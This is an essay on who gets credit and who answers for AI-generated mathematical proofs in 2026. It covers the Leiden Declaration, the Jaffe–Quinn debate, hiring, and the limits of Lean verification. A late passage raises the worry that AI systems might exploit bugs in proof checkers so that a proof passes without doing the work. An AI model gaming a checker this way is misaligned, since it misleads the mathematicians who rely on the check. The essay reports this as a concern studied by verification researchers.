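# Credit and Responsibility for Research Results Produced by AI

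## What an author's name promises, and what AI changes

Readers use an author's name on a research paper to identify whom to credit for the result and whom to hold responsible for it. Credit is recognition for a contribution, and it takes the form of authorship, citations, prizes and jobs. Responsibility is the duty to explain, defend and correct the result, and to bear the penalty if the work was careless. By long custom, the same people receive the credit and bear the responsibility.

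In 2026 that custom stopped fitting many results, most visibly in mathematics, because AI systems had begun to produce whole arguments that no person devised. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes more than 700 manuscripts, on nearly 400 families of problems, that the AI company OpenAI released on 6 October. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) found "tremendous ideas" in them, but also atrocious writing, poor attribution and some outright errors. Someone should get credit for the ideas and answer for the errors, but it is no longer obvious that the same person should do both, or that there is a suitable person for either. Much of the debate has centered on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of values and recommendations that sixteen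 researchers published on 2 June.

### Why one name carries both

Definitions of authorship usually require original content, a substantial contribution and accountability for the work, according to *greCAPTCHA* (2026), a study of how to assess whether people understand the papers they submit. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identity numbers for AI scientists, describes accountability as standing behind one's claims, correcting errors and accepting the consequences of misconduct.

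Credit and responsibility are joined for a practical reason. Most readers of a paper cannot check it, or could do so only with weeks of work, so they need some other reason to believe it. An author who may win a job with a true theorem and lose a reputation over a false one has a strong motive to check before publishing. Little else provides that motive, because employers hardly supervise the work. The August 2026 essay *Math after AI* points out that universities pay researchers' salaries but largely leave it to the scholarly community to judge what the research is worth. Credit also gives people a reason to publish. The same essay recalls that mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy won posts in equation-solving duels, and so kept methods such as the solution of the cubic equation secret.

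Readers could also once take an author's name on a hard new proof as evidence that the author understood it, since there was hardly any other way to produce one. Max Weinreich (2026), who wants mathematicians to reject AI altogether, holds in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* that the main purpose of papers is to certify that someone has practised mathematics and reached a complete understanding of a piece of it. Hadari and Koberda think the connection between authorship and understanding was always looser. People produce some papers by mechanical manipulation with little thought about what it means, and a person can study an AI-generated proof until they understand it deeply. That seems right, and it limits the damage, because authors can still show that they understand a paper even though readers can no longer presume it.

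### How a mathematical claim gets checked

A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads, without gaps, from axioms and established results to the statement being proved. In practice, authors skip the steps they expect a specialist to fill in, so checking a proof takes skill as well as patience.

Authors usually post a paper first as a preprint, a version that anyone can read online (for mathematicians, mostly on the server arXiv) before any referee has approved it. Then they send it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists to read it and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. These referees are volunteers and get little credit. Their approval makes an error less likely, but the author is still responsible for the paper. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of July 2026, observes that nearly all mathematics now spreads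 through preprints, with journals adding only some prestige. So when most readers first use a result, the author's name may be the only guarantee they have.

A formal proof offers another kind of guarantee. A person or AI system writes it in a computer language so that software can check every step. Most recent formal proofs use Lean, which is both a language and a proof checker. Rocq and Isabelle are older alternatives, and Lean's users maintain a shared library of verified mathematics called Mathlib (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, 2026). Terence Tao points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that once the software accepts a proof, its correctness no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. Formal proofs now extend to the most famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose November 2026 proof is about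 seventeen million lines of Lean.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Someone has to read the definitions and the theorem and confirm that they match the ordinary ones, because a mistake there would produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A formal proof also doesn't show whether the idea was new or whose it was.

### How much of the argument the AI supplied

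A rough three-level scale of AI involvement is enough for questions of credit and responsibility. At the lowest level, AI is a tool that handles supporting tasks while a person supplies the argument. Tao used AI to search the literature, generate diagrams, autocomplete text and convert lecture slides into an essay, but the essay's argument is still Tao's.

Further up, AI is a collaborator that supplies some steps while people supply others. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes how researchers and an AI system together reached a rigorous proof in homogenization theory, the study of how a material with a fine internal structure behaves like a uniform one at large scale. People verified the proof step by step. The team wrote in October 2025 that hallucination and misplaced confidence made fully autonomous proofs impossible.

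That judgement lasted less than a year. At the top of the scale, AI generates the whole argument, and Weinreich describes an unusually clean test of this. Ronnie Cheng had completed a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics that studies independence in the abstract. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the same problem to Danus, an AI system that had no access to Cheng's work. Danus solved the problem and wrote a paper with an equivalent proof. Cheng, Shurui Liu and Guoxiong Gao published their account in July 2026.

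A result is AI-assisted if its central argument is at least partly human, which covers AI used as a tool or as a collaborator. It is AI-generated if an AI system produced the central argument, regardless of who posed the problem or wrote up the answer. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) has nearly the same three grades (tool, partner, autonomous agent), *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) has five, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six, from no scientific autonomy to a system that picks its own problems. The longer scales mainly measure how far a system runs without human intervention, which is slightly different from who produced the argument. A person can supervise closely and add nothing to the argument, or type the decisive idea in one line and not intervene again. One project can also involve several levels, for example if AI generates one lemma and only tidies the prose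 of another.

Readers often cannot tell how much of a paper AI produced. In late September 2026, a journal asked one of the two authors, Hadari and Koberda, for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. As he read, he came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A note at the end disclosed AI help, but so vaguely that it could equally have described a little assistance or complete generation. He did not feel deceived and had no particular doubts about the paper's correctness, but he felt that it should meet different standards from one that a person had written a year earlier, and he struggled to work out why.

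### Where credit and responsibility come apart

Part of the answer is probably that an author's name no longer guarantees much. Acceptance by a prestigious venue can still make a career, while one more submission now takes almost no effort, and its author need not have understood or verified any of it. *greCAPTCHA* calls this an accountability gap. Weinreich compares the human in such cases to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of either a win and a loss or two draws, but nobody would think the win meant anything or ask the novice to justify a move.

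The opposite complaint is that people who use AI bear the full blame when a result is wrong, because a human decided to publish it, but get only part of the credit when it is right, because others attribute the good parts to the system. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) takes this "credit–blame asymmetry" from work by Porsdam Mann and colleagues in 2023, and concludes that authorship should rest with a human who can give reasons for the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. The complaint about fairness is persuasive for people who collaborate with AI, but much less so for someone who just typed a prompt and has lost hardly any credit they had earned. In both cases, though, fewer people will volunteer to answer for a result if doing so brings all of the risk and little of the reward.

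Something like that may already be happening. By August 2026, the Erdős problems database, a website that tracks the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many of them are likely to be correct. But for a substantial number, no expert had come forward to verify and vouch for the proof, and several submitters had said they were not qualified to do so.

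Gowers considers an extreme case in which AI systems read the literature, solve the problems they find there and formalize the solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. He argues that a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. His argument about credit is persuasive, but the one about responsibility is slightly overstated, since someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the right one and that the sources are properly credited. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) reports a panel at which journal editors agreed that authors must be able to defend their research. An audience member asked who should get the credit when a powerful system does correct and creative work but cannot be a coauthor, and the discussion left the question open.

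### The Leiden Declaration

The Declaration grew out of a workshop, "Mechanization and Mathematical Research", at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, philosophers, historians and computer scientists. Commelin and colleagues, who organised the meeting, report that some participants looked forward to handing over the tedious parts of proof writing, while others suspected that those parts held something essential to the craft. The organisers called for a non-binding "living statement of ethical principles" and compared it with the statement on recombinant DNA from the 1975 Asilomar conference.

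Some participants began drafting at the workshop, and Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened a working group of sixteen that spent the next eight months on the text. Michael Harris, a member of the group, wrote on the blog siliconreckoner that the members' relations to AI were "extremely varied". The finished text was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body, as well as the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute described the recommendations as "intentionally modest". Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* counted just over 130 signatories on the day of publication. By 24 November 2026 there were 4,445, some from other fields.

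The drafters name five values and set a threat against each.

| Value | Threat from AI |
|---|---|
| Proof gives the highest degree of certainty and shows why a conclusion is true. | AI produces plausible arguments that are wrong and hard to tell from proofs. Formal versions may mistranslate the human statement, and reviewers come under growing pressure. |
| Results have specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. | Models often return other people's ideas without citing them. Many also rest on data that developers got by exploiting licences and access arrangements never meant for AI, or by violating copyright. |
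| Anyone can in principle check an argument, without proprietary knowledge or equipment. | Hiring and funding start to reward AI use for its own sake, at the expense of people who lack access to the systems or refuse to use them. |
| Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, on market timelines and often without the information that evaluation requires. |
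| Mathematics produces understanding and judgement, and mathematicians choose its direction themselves. | Companies draw research towards problems that suit automation, and the field may permanently lose some of its understanding. |

The pairs do not all match closely. The threat beside named authorship concerns citation and copyright, which is to say credit. It leaves out the chance that nobody will be in a position to answer for a result. The drafters deal with that among their 23 recommendations, where they place responsibility for correctness and for citations exclusively on the human authors. (A companion recommendation, that credit too should go only to humans, has drawn more dispute.)

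Some of the threats have eased more than others. Gowers, who attended the workshop but did not sign, wrote in July that plausible but false proofs worried him less than they had in September, because the best models hallucinated less and formalization had become easier. He had just used an AI system to formalize a complicated paper in Lean without knowing any Lean. Calegari's verdict on the OpenAI manuscripts three months later suggests that errors were still a worry, though a smaller one, and that attribution was almost as much of a worry as before. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports that following the principles while using AI improved the team's understanding of the subject and its relations with colleagues, though this is one team's account of its own work.

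The critics' main complaint is that the drafters defend a culture of individual ownership of results that may not be worth preserving if AI can advance mathematics without it. Gowers makes this complaint gently, and David Bachman makes it more bluntly in *The Leiden Declaration*.

People are publishing AI-generated results now, whoever is right about the long run, and each of them has decisions to make. How should credit be divided among the person who had the idea, the person or AI that found the proof, and the person who made it intelligible? Who has checked the argument, and who will take responsibility for it? Which earlier work does it draw on, when the model's output doesn't reliably identify its sources? If someone else has an unpublished or competing proof, what does the person publishing owe them? Whose names go at the top of the paper? How much should readers be told about what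 the AI did and how closely anyone directed it? If the result is wrong, who corrects it, who is penalized, and could someone harmed by the error go to court? And when AI has carried out nearly every step, from choosing the question to writing the text, how can anyone judge the process?

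## Sharing credit between ideas, proofs and explanations

Long before AI could come up with mathematical ideas or prove them, mathematicians were arguing about how to divide credit between whoever has an idea and whoever proves it. Their fullest debate, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1993 and 1994, was about string theorists and others trained in physics who had begun to make striking mathematical claims without proving them. Very senior mathematicians praised this work, and some of their colleagues started to imitate it. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1993) argued that the new style could do a lot of good or a lot of damage, depending largely on who got the credit.

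### What Jaffe and Quinn proposed

Jaffe and Quinn divided mathematical work into a speculative stage and a rigorous one. People first develop intuitions, make conjectures and sketch reasons why these might be true. Then they correct the conjectures and make them reliable by proving them. Jaffe and Quinn called the speculative stage "theoretical mathematics", after theoretical physics, and compared proof to the experiments that correct physicists' theories. By about 1900, European physicists had split into theorists and experimentalists. Most mathematicians still did both the speculating and the proving, so they had few customs for sharing credit between them.

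Speculation has often helped mathematics. The Weil conjectures in algebraic geometry came with an outline of how to approach them, and mathematicians celebrated Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne for carrying it out. Daniel Gorenstein drew up a program for classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, and assigned parts of it to an informal team, whose proof fills an estimated 15,000 journal pages. In such cases everyone knew early on that the plan was speculative, and the main credit went to whoever found the proof.

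In most of the harmful cases, people presented guesses as results. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation, and as late as 1946 André Weil felt obliged to defend an interest in the subject. In Jaffe and Quinn's view, Henri Poincaré claimed too much and proved too little in his 1895 paper on topology, and the field took fifteen or twenty years to get going. They think honest mistakes do less harm. A faulty proof of "Dehn's lemma", a basic statement about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, appeared in 1910. Once somebody found the error, the lemma became an important conjecture, which Papakyriakopoulos proved in 1957.

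Jaffe had experienced the problem himself. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory that Jaffe, Glimm and Spencer had also been trying to prove. Jaffe's group resumed its work after two years with no sign of a proof. It eventually found two proofs, and a couple of years later Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

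The harms Jaffe and Quinn list include theorists going astray without proof to correct them, readers not knowing which results are safe to build on, and students copying the glamorous style without the discipline behind it. The harm that matters most for credit is what they call a "dead area". Mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result, so once somebody well known, X, has claimed a theorem, the person who does the hard work of proving it is seen as having only filled in the details of X's theorem. If X had called it a conjecture, the same work would have counted as proving X's conjecture. People therefore avoid working on the proof, and the gap may last until someone fills it as a by-product of other work.

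As a remedy, Jaffe and Quinn proposed "truth in advertising", meaning that authors should either provide a complete proof or acknowledge that their work is theoretical and incomplete. For incomplete work, they said, the community should reserve a major share of the credit for whoever eventually proves the result. They wanted referees and editors to enforce this distinction and students to learn about it.

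A paper's wording should make clear whether its results are proved. In speculative work, authors should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "motivation" or "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally the title and abstract would include a word such as "speculative", so that citations of the paper also carry the warning. Other authors could cite the paper as inspiration or to explain why a question matters, but they should be careful about relying on it in a rigorous proof.

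Jaffe and Quinn wanted journals to print a research announcement only if it summarized a full paper that a journal had already accepted. They wanted anyone who cited unpublished work to say whether it was a complete preprint or just an announcement. Preliminary news could appear in a magazine's news column or on an electronic bulletin board, as long as nobody confused that with refereed publication. They thought any mathematics journal could reasonably consider speculative papers if authors followed all of these recommendations.

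### The replies

Richard Palais, the editor who handled the article, explained in his *Editor's column* that he sought reactions by sending advance copies to everyone Jaffe and Quinn had mentioned by name and to others he knew had definite opinions. He also warned readers not to treat the replies as a referendum.

Jaffe and Quinn mentioned the topologist William Thurston, among others. They wrote that his geometrization theorem, about the possible shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces, came with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and had become a roadblock for many researchers. Thurston replied in an essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Mathematicians still quote it as a general statement of what their subject is for, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that they often forget he was defending his own work.

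Thurston thought Jaffe and Quinn were measuring the wrong thing, because he saw mathematicians as trying to advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems as only part of that. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colors suffice for any map, the result caused much controversy. Thurston thought this was more because people wanted a proof they could understand than because they doubted the theorem. He also thought the emphasis on "theorem-credits" held mathematics back, because whoever proves a theorem depends on ideas from many other people, and the theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it.

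Thurston's best evidence is what happened in foliations, a branch of geometry he entered as a graduate student. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. He was sure plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained. He blamed the decline on his papers, which assumed background that few people had, and on newcomers seeing little credit left to win.

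Thurston worked differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, spent much of his effort explaining the background, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. This let other people earn credit, including for other proofs of his geometrization theorem, and the field flourished.

This is one man's account of his own career, and people leave fields for many reasons. But it describes a case that Jaffe and Quinn's diagnosis doesn't cover. They blame dead areas on claims without proofs, but Thurston had proved his theorems about foliations and published the main ones, so labelling unproved claims would not have helped. Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, also admits that he was in a position not to feel much need to compete for credit, which made it easier to leave some for others.

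In the other published *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, Michael Atiyah agreed that people should distinguish rigorous results from heuristic ones, but he found the article's tone too authoritarian and thought that a new field needs a more buccaneering style. Saunders Mac Lane took nearly the opposite view, arguing that mathematics rests on proof and has no need to copy the habits of physics. Another objection was that "theoretical mathematics" already existted under the name of applied mathematics, and was much bigger than pure mathematics. A further complaint was that Jaffe and Quinn seemed to want to place conditions on the use of one of the few well-developed connections between fields.

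In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn called Thurston's essay extremely thoughtful and accepted that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. But they felt that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling and from proof as the final goal of the written record. They suggested that his analysis might suit other sciences better, since those have weaker tools for establishing what is reliable. They had a point, because Thurston says little about how to label a guess, but he explicitly wasn't asking for weaker standards of proof. The two sides were mostly worried about different problems, and AI has brought back both problems.

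### Trying the rules on AI results

An AI-generated proof that nobody has checked is close to what Jaffe and Quinn meant by theoretical mathematics. It may well be right, but somebody has to do a lot of work to find out. *First Proof*, a set of ten research-level problems that eleven mathematicians released in February 2026, gave an early example. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes the results in his 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. By the mathematician Daniel Litt's count, AI systems and the people supervising them correctly solved between six and eight of the problems across all attempts. They also produced a lot of garbage, and OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were correct.

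The rule about acknowledging incomplete work applies to unchecked AI results with little change. Whoever posts one should say that no one has checked it and expect to share the credit with whoever checks it.

A machine-checked proof is harder to classify. It is more rigorous than nearly anything mathematicians published in 1993, yet there may be nobody who understands it. Jaffe and Quinn's labels don't cover understanding, because they range only from speculation to rigor. Thurston objected to this single scale in his reply, and AI has made his objection much more pressing. Readers now need to know whether a person or a proof checker has verified the argument, and whether anyone can explain it.

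The rule about wording needs only small changes. "Theorem" is the right word for the result of a formal proof once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement means what it should. "Conjecture" seems too weak for an unchecked AI argument that is complete on paper, so "claimed proof" would probably be more informative. A warning in the title is more useful than it was in 1993 because there are so many more papers. Jaffe and Quinn thought the community could cope with a few doubtful papers but that large numbers would be a disaster. Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected parts of mathematics. Harlev doesn't know how many of the extra papers are bad, but argues that journals and referees will not be able to handle this rate of growth either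 way.

The old caution against basing a proof on speculative work still applies when citing anything unchecked. It applies much less to a formal proof, which another formal proof can import directly.

The rule about announcements is the most outdated. It covered what journals should print, but most mathematics now reaches its readers as preprints, and AI companies can publicize results without a journal. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* complains that new AI-generated results appear on social media every week, often poorly explained. (The letter protests against an event that Caltech planned for 30 October 2026, where participants would use $2 million of credits from Anthropic and OpenAI to prompt AI models to solve open problems.) The rule's distinction between an announcement and a complete preprint is still worth keeping. Jaffe's group lost time because it could not inspect the proof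 that Dobrushin and Minlos seemed to have. A company whose model has already written out a proof can post it with the announcement, so it has little excuse for putting anyone in that position.

Publishing AI results in journals as labelled speculation would not work well, because there are too many of them and each paper would still need a referee. A public repository may suit them better. Leo Torres (2026), in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes one that Terence Tao announced on his blog on 24 October, where mathematicians annotate and revise OpenAI's October write-ups, repairing unclear proofs and incomplete citations. This work is useful, but almost none of it earns credit under the old customs.

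### Should the explainer get the reserved share?

In 1993, Jaffe and Quinn argued that when a claim comes before its proof, the community should reserve credit for the proof, because nobody will do that necessary work once someone else has been credited with the result. With a machine-checked proof, the explanation comes later. If their argument was good, it seems to support reserving credit for explanations too.

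Bessis gives an example from early 2026. Volunteers from the community around Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had spent years formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which earned her a Fields Medal in 2022. The startup Math Inc drew on their work, stopped communicating, and then announced that its AI had finished the job. The result was about 200,000 lines of Lean code that no one could easily reuse. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich uses the term "canonization" for the missing step of turning a one-off formalization into general mathematics that fits with the rest of the library. He says this is extremely difficult and slow, and Math Inc had already taken the credit for the first formalization. Patrick Massot, a formal proof expert, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised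 young people to choose less shiny projects.

That is a dead area in Jaffe and Quinn's sense, except that a complete and checked proof caused it. Something similar happened to foliations. Bessis also admits that he created a dead area of the kind Jaffe and Quinn described. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of his last invited conference talk, and never wrote down the proof. He hoped a bright young mathematician would pick it up, but later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so.

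The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* complains more generally that after each AI announcement, research mathematicians have to verify, spread or sometimes discredit the result, without pay or credit.

There is a good case against giving the reserved share to explainers, though. A proof is either complete or not, at least in principle, whereas an explanation's success depends on its audience. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain parts of his geometrization proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but not to topologists. A committee would have to judge whether someone had made a result understood, and which audience counted, and it might favour its friends. Even Bessis, who wants mathematicians to stop valuing themselves by theorems, accepts that this practice helped to protect the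 field from arbitrariness and nepotism.

AI may also become good at explaining. In early 2026 Bessis rated the models' ability to canonize formal proofs as barely above zero. But he also thought the *First Proof* questions were very far from the greatest achievements in mathematics, and by November AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If people reserve credit for explanation because they think only humans can do it, they may soon have to change the rule again. Someone who posts an AI-generated explanation has no better claim to credit than someone who posts an AI-generated proof.

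Some proofs aren't worth explaining. Thurston expected his proof of the geometrization theorem to have only temporary logical value, because a proof of the full conjecture would probably use other methods and make his obsolete. Guaranteeing a share of credit for explaining each of OpenAI's October manuscripts would encourage people to improve the presentation of arguments that nobody needs.

These objections are strong enough to rule out a fixed share, but they are much weaker against giving explainers credit of their own. The custom of crediting each result only once should end. Someone who finds a shorter proof, introduces a definition that other people adopt, or gets a usable version into Mathlib has produced something new that others can inspect and cite. A committee can reward that work without deciding who "really" solved the problem or reducing the credit given to whoever solved it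 first.

Harlev's experience shows how far present incentives are from this. He used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. After verifying the proof, he spent three weeks refining it with his advisor, until the argument flowed naturally and the key new ideas stood out. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish first. The refinement may be his most valuable contribution, but for a student looking for a job, spending three weeks on it was mostly a risk.

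### Can theorems still pay for a career?

Bessis argues that the problem goes beyond explanations. Mathematicians have long treated theorems as the only thing that earns a good job, and regarded definitions and exposition as minor work. He thinks this was tolerable because people could rarely solve a big conjecture without inventing a new way to think about it, so rewarding the solution also rewarded the idea.

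His own career illustrates the point. He made his name by proving the well-known K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. The proof depended on a definition from another of his preprints, which he never submitted to a journal. He considers the definitions in that preprint much better mathematics than the proof.

Bessis argues that AI systems weaken the link between theorems and ideas because they can solve problems by combining what is already in the literature. He calls the stock of undiscovered connections between existing results "the Overhang". A mathematician might read a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, while a model can train on nearly all of them. Bessis fears that people will painstakingly develop the concepts and AI systems will beat them to the theorems. If theorems remain the only work that officially earns credit, he writes, all research mathematicians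 risk becoming "demonetized" within a few years. He wants them to tell the public plainly that the product of mathematics is understanding, and to reconsider how they evaluate one another.

One of his predictions was more accurate than he expected. He imagined an AI lab spending a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof that no one could read. He called this the nuclear scenario and didn't think events would follow it exactly. The real proof arrived within the year and was more than eight times as long.

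A mathematics professor who commented on the essay doubted that Bessis is right about what mathematicians reward. The mathematicians this professor meets, including some very good ones, don't seem to live by any such code and care more about what a person brings to their intellectual community. The professor suspected that researchers at elite schools feel more threatened than those who see teaching as an essential part of the job, and added that outsiders probably assume mathematicians get paid to teach anyway. Bessis's own story partly supports the professor's view. Other researchers have cited his unpublished preprint dozens of times, and its language appears in a 700-page book, so definitions did earn him some recognition.

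Bessis explains convincingly why theorems have become a poor measure of a mathematician. The more serious difficulty is what should replace them, and his answer is much less developed. He acknowledges that understanding is hard to measure. He suggests an openly subjective scale for judging AI systems, like the levels of automation for self-driving cars, but that wouldn't help a committee choose between two job candidates.

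Harlev, as someone about to look for work, reaches a similar conclusion. If only the first person to solve an important problem gets rewarded, the best strategy is to have AI solve as many as possible, as fast as possible, and to write up the results only as well as necessary. Once some people do this, everyone else has to follow or fall behind. Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma that only changing the incentives can resolve.

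### Hiring in autumn 2026

Early-career researchers have the most to lose while the division of credit stays unsettled, as Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff point out in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), a survey of graduate students and postdocs that includes a section on careers and the job market. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Sophie Huiberts writes that applicants don't know how a committee will value a paper if it learns that they didn't come up with the proof, and that committees no longer know how to define excellent research.

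Reformers made concrete proposals that autumn, but committees seem to have made few changes. In September, Harlev urged committees to rewrite that season's job listings to name the activities they expected to stay valuable as AI improved. He let each department choose the activities because he thought waiting for the whole discipline to agree would take too long. The changes he could point to were at journals and conferences, some of which had started to limit how many papers an author may submit or to require clearer writing.

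Huiberts proposes that committees judge each candidate on a research statement and three papers that the candidate selects. Every hiring committee she has served on already worked this way, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. Research funders in Germany and the Netherlands also assess applicants on a small number of publications. The rule removes the reward for publishing large numbers of papers, because a fourth paper adds almost nothing to an application. However, it doesn't show who thought of the arguments in the three selected papers, and an applicant could have AI generate all of them.

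Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who teach at MIT, address that problem in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They want the profession to move away from what they call an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. They propose relying more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, and no longer treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. A candidate who has only passed on a model's proof will struggle to answer an hour of questions about it. But such interviews take a lot of experts' time, and they favor people who think quickly in front of strangers, which is a different skill from doing mathematics well.

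Harvard did change its hiring that autumn, but the change affects which subjects get jobs and doesn't settle how a committee should judge a theorem that the applicant's AI system proved. Abigail Gerstein and Amann Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, report that its science departments opened at least five searches for faculty who will apply AI to their work, after a dean presented themed searches as the way to get new positions during a hiring freeze. The three listed on the university's hiring website by late September were in statistics and the life sciences.

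The two proposals work better together for this purpose. A committee could read three papers and then question the candidate closely about one of them, including how the idea arose and what the AI contributed. The committee would learn whether the candidate understands the work, and the candidate would have a reason to spend three weeks making a proof clear.

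## Checking the result and deciding who answers for it

Questioning a candidate for an hour can show whether they understand a proof, but not whether the proof is correct. For many AI-generated results, the main evidence of correctness is a check in Lean, which announcements often mention only briefly. Anyone who wants to rely on such a result needs to know which parts Lean verified and who verified the rest.

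### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean user writes definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof, usually with commands that fill in the routine steps. Lean expands the proof into a very long sequence of elementary inferences. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. If it accepts them all, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the author found the proof.

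People still have to check which axioms a proof uses, because a Lean file can add new ones. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. They let a user treat statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and merge objects that count as the same. An author who got stuck could declare the missing step as a fourth axiom, or write "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. Anyone checking the proof can catch either one by running a single command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on.

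The formal statement is harder to check, because a mistake there can leave everything looking in order. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. In other words, for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Here is a careless attempt to write that in Lean:

```
theorem twin_primes :
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)
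```

The arrow means "if … then", so the code means that for every N there is some p such that, *if* p is larger than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. This is true regardless of which numbers are prime, because p can be 0, which is never larger than N, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this statement under the name of a famous problem. To state the real problem, the author should have written "and" (∧) instead of the arrow.

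Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, gives a milder example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the numbers to be zero, which makes it false. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. The twin-prime mistake is more dangerous because the proof succeeds.

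An expert can spot either mistake in a minute, but some statements are much longer. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false and so impossible to prove.

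Sometimes the Lean code does not attempt a paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it did.

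A Lean check doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct either. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarizes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can then be certain even if the published argument for it is wrong.

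Finally, the checker itself may have a bug. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean displaying a bogus few-line proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean's developers have long advised people to export important proofs and run them through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. This became more urgent in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers and people began to worry that an AI system might exploit one instead of doing the proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

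His own answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The proof still assumes set theory, but so does most of mathematics.

### Two proofs that outgrew their referees

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem long before AI. When Appel and Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, they reduced it to nearly 2,000 map configurations and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them. Readers could follow the strategy, but nobody could repeat the calculations by hand. Georges Gonthier settled the remaining doubts in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, now called Rocq.

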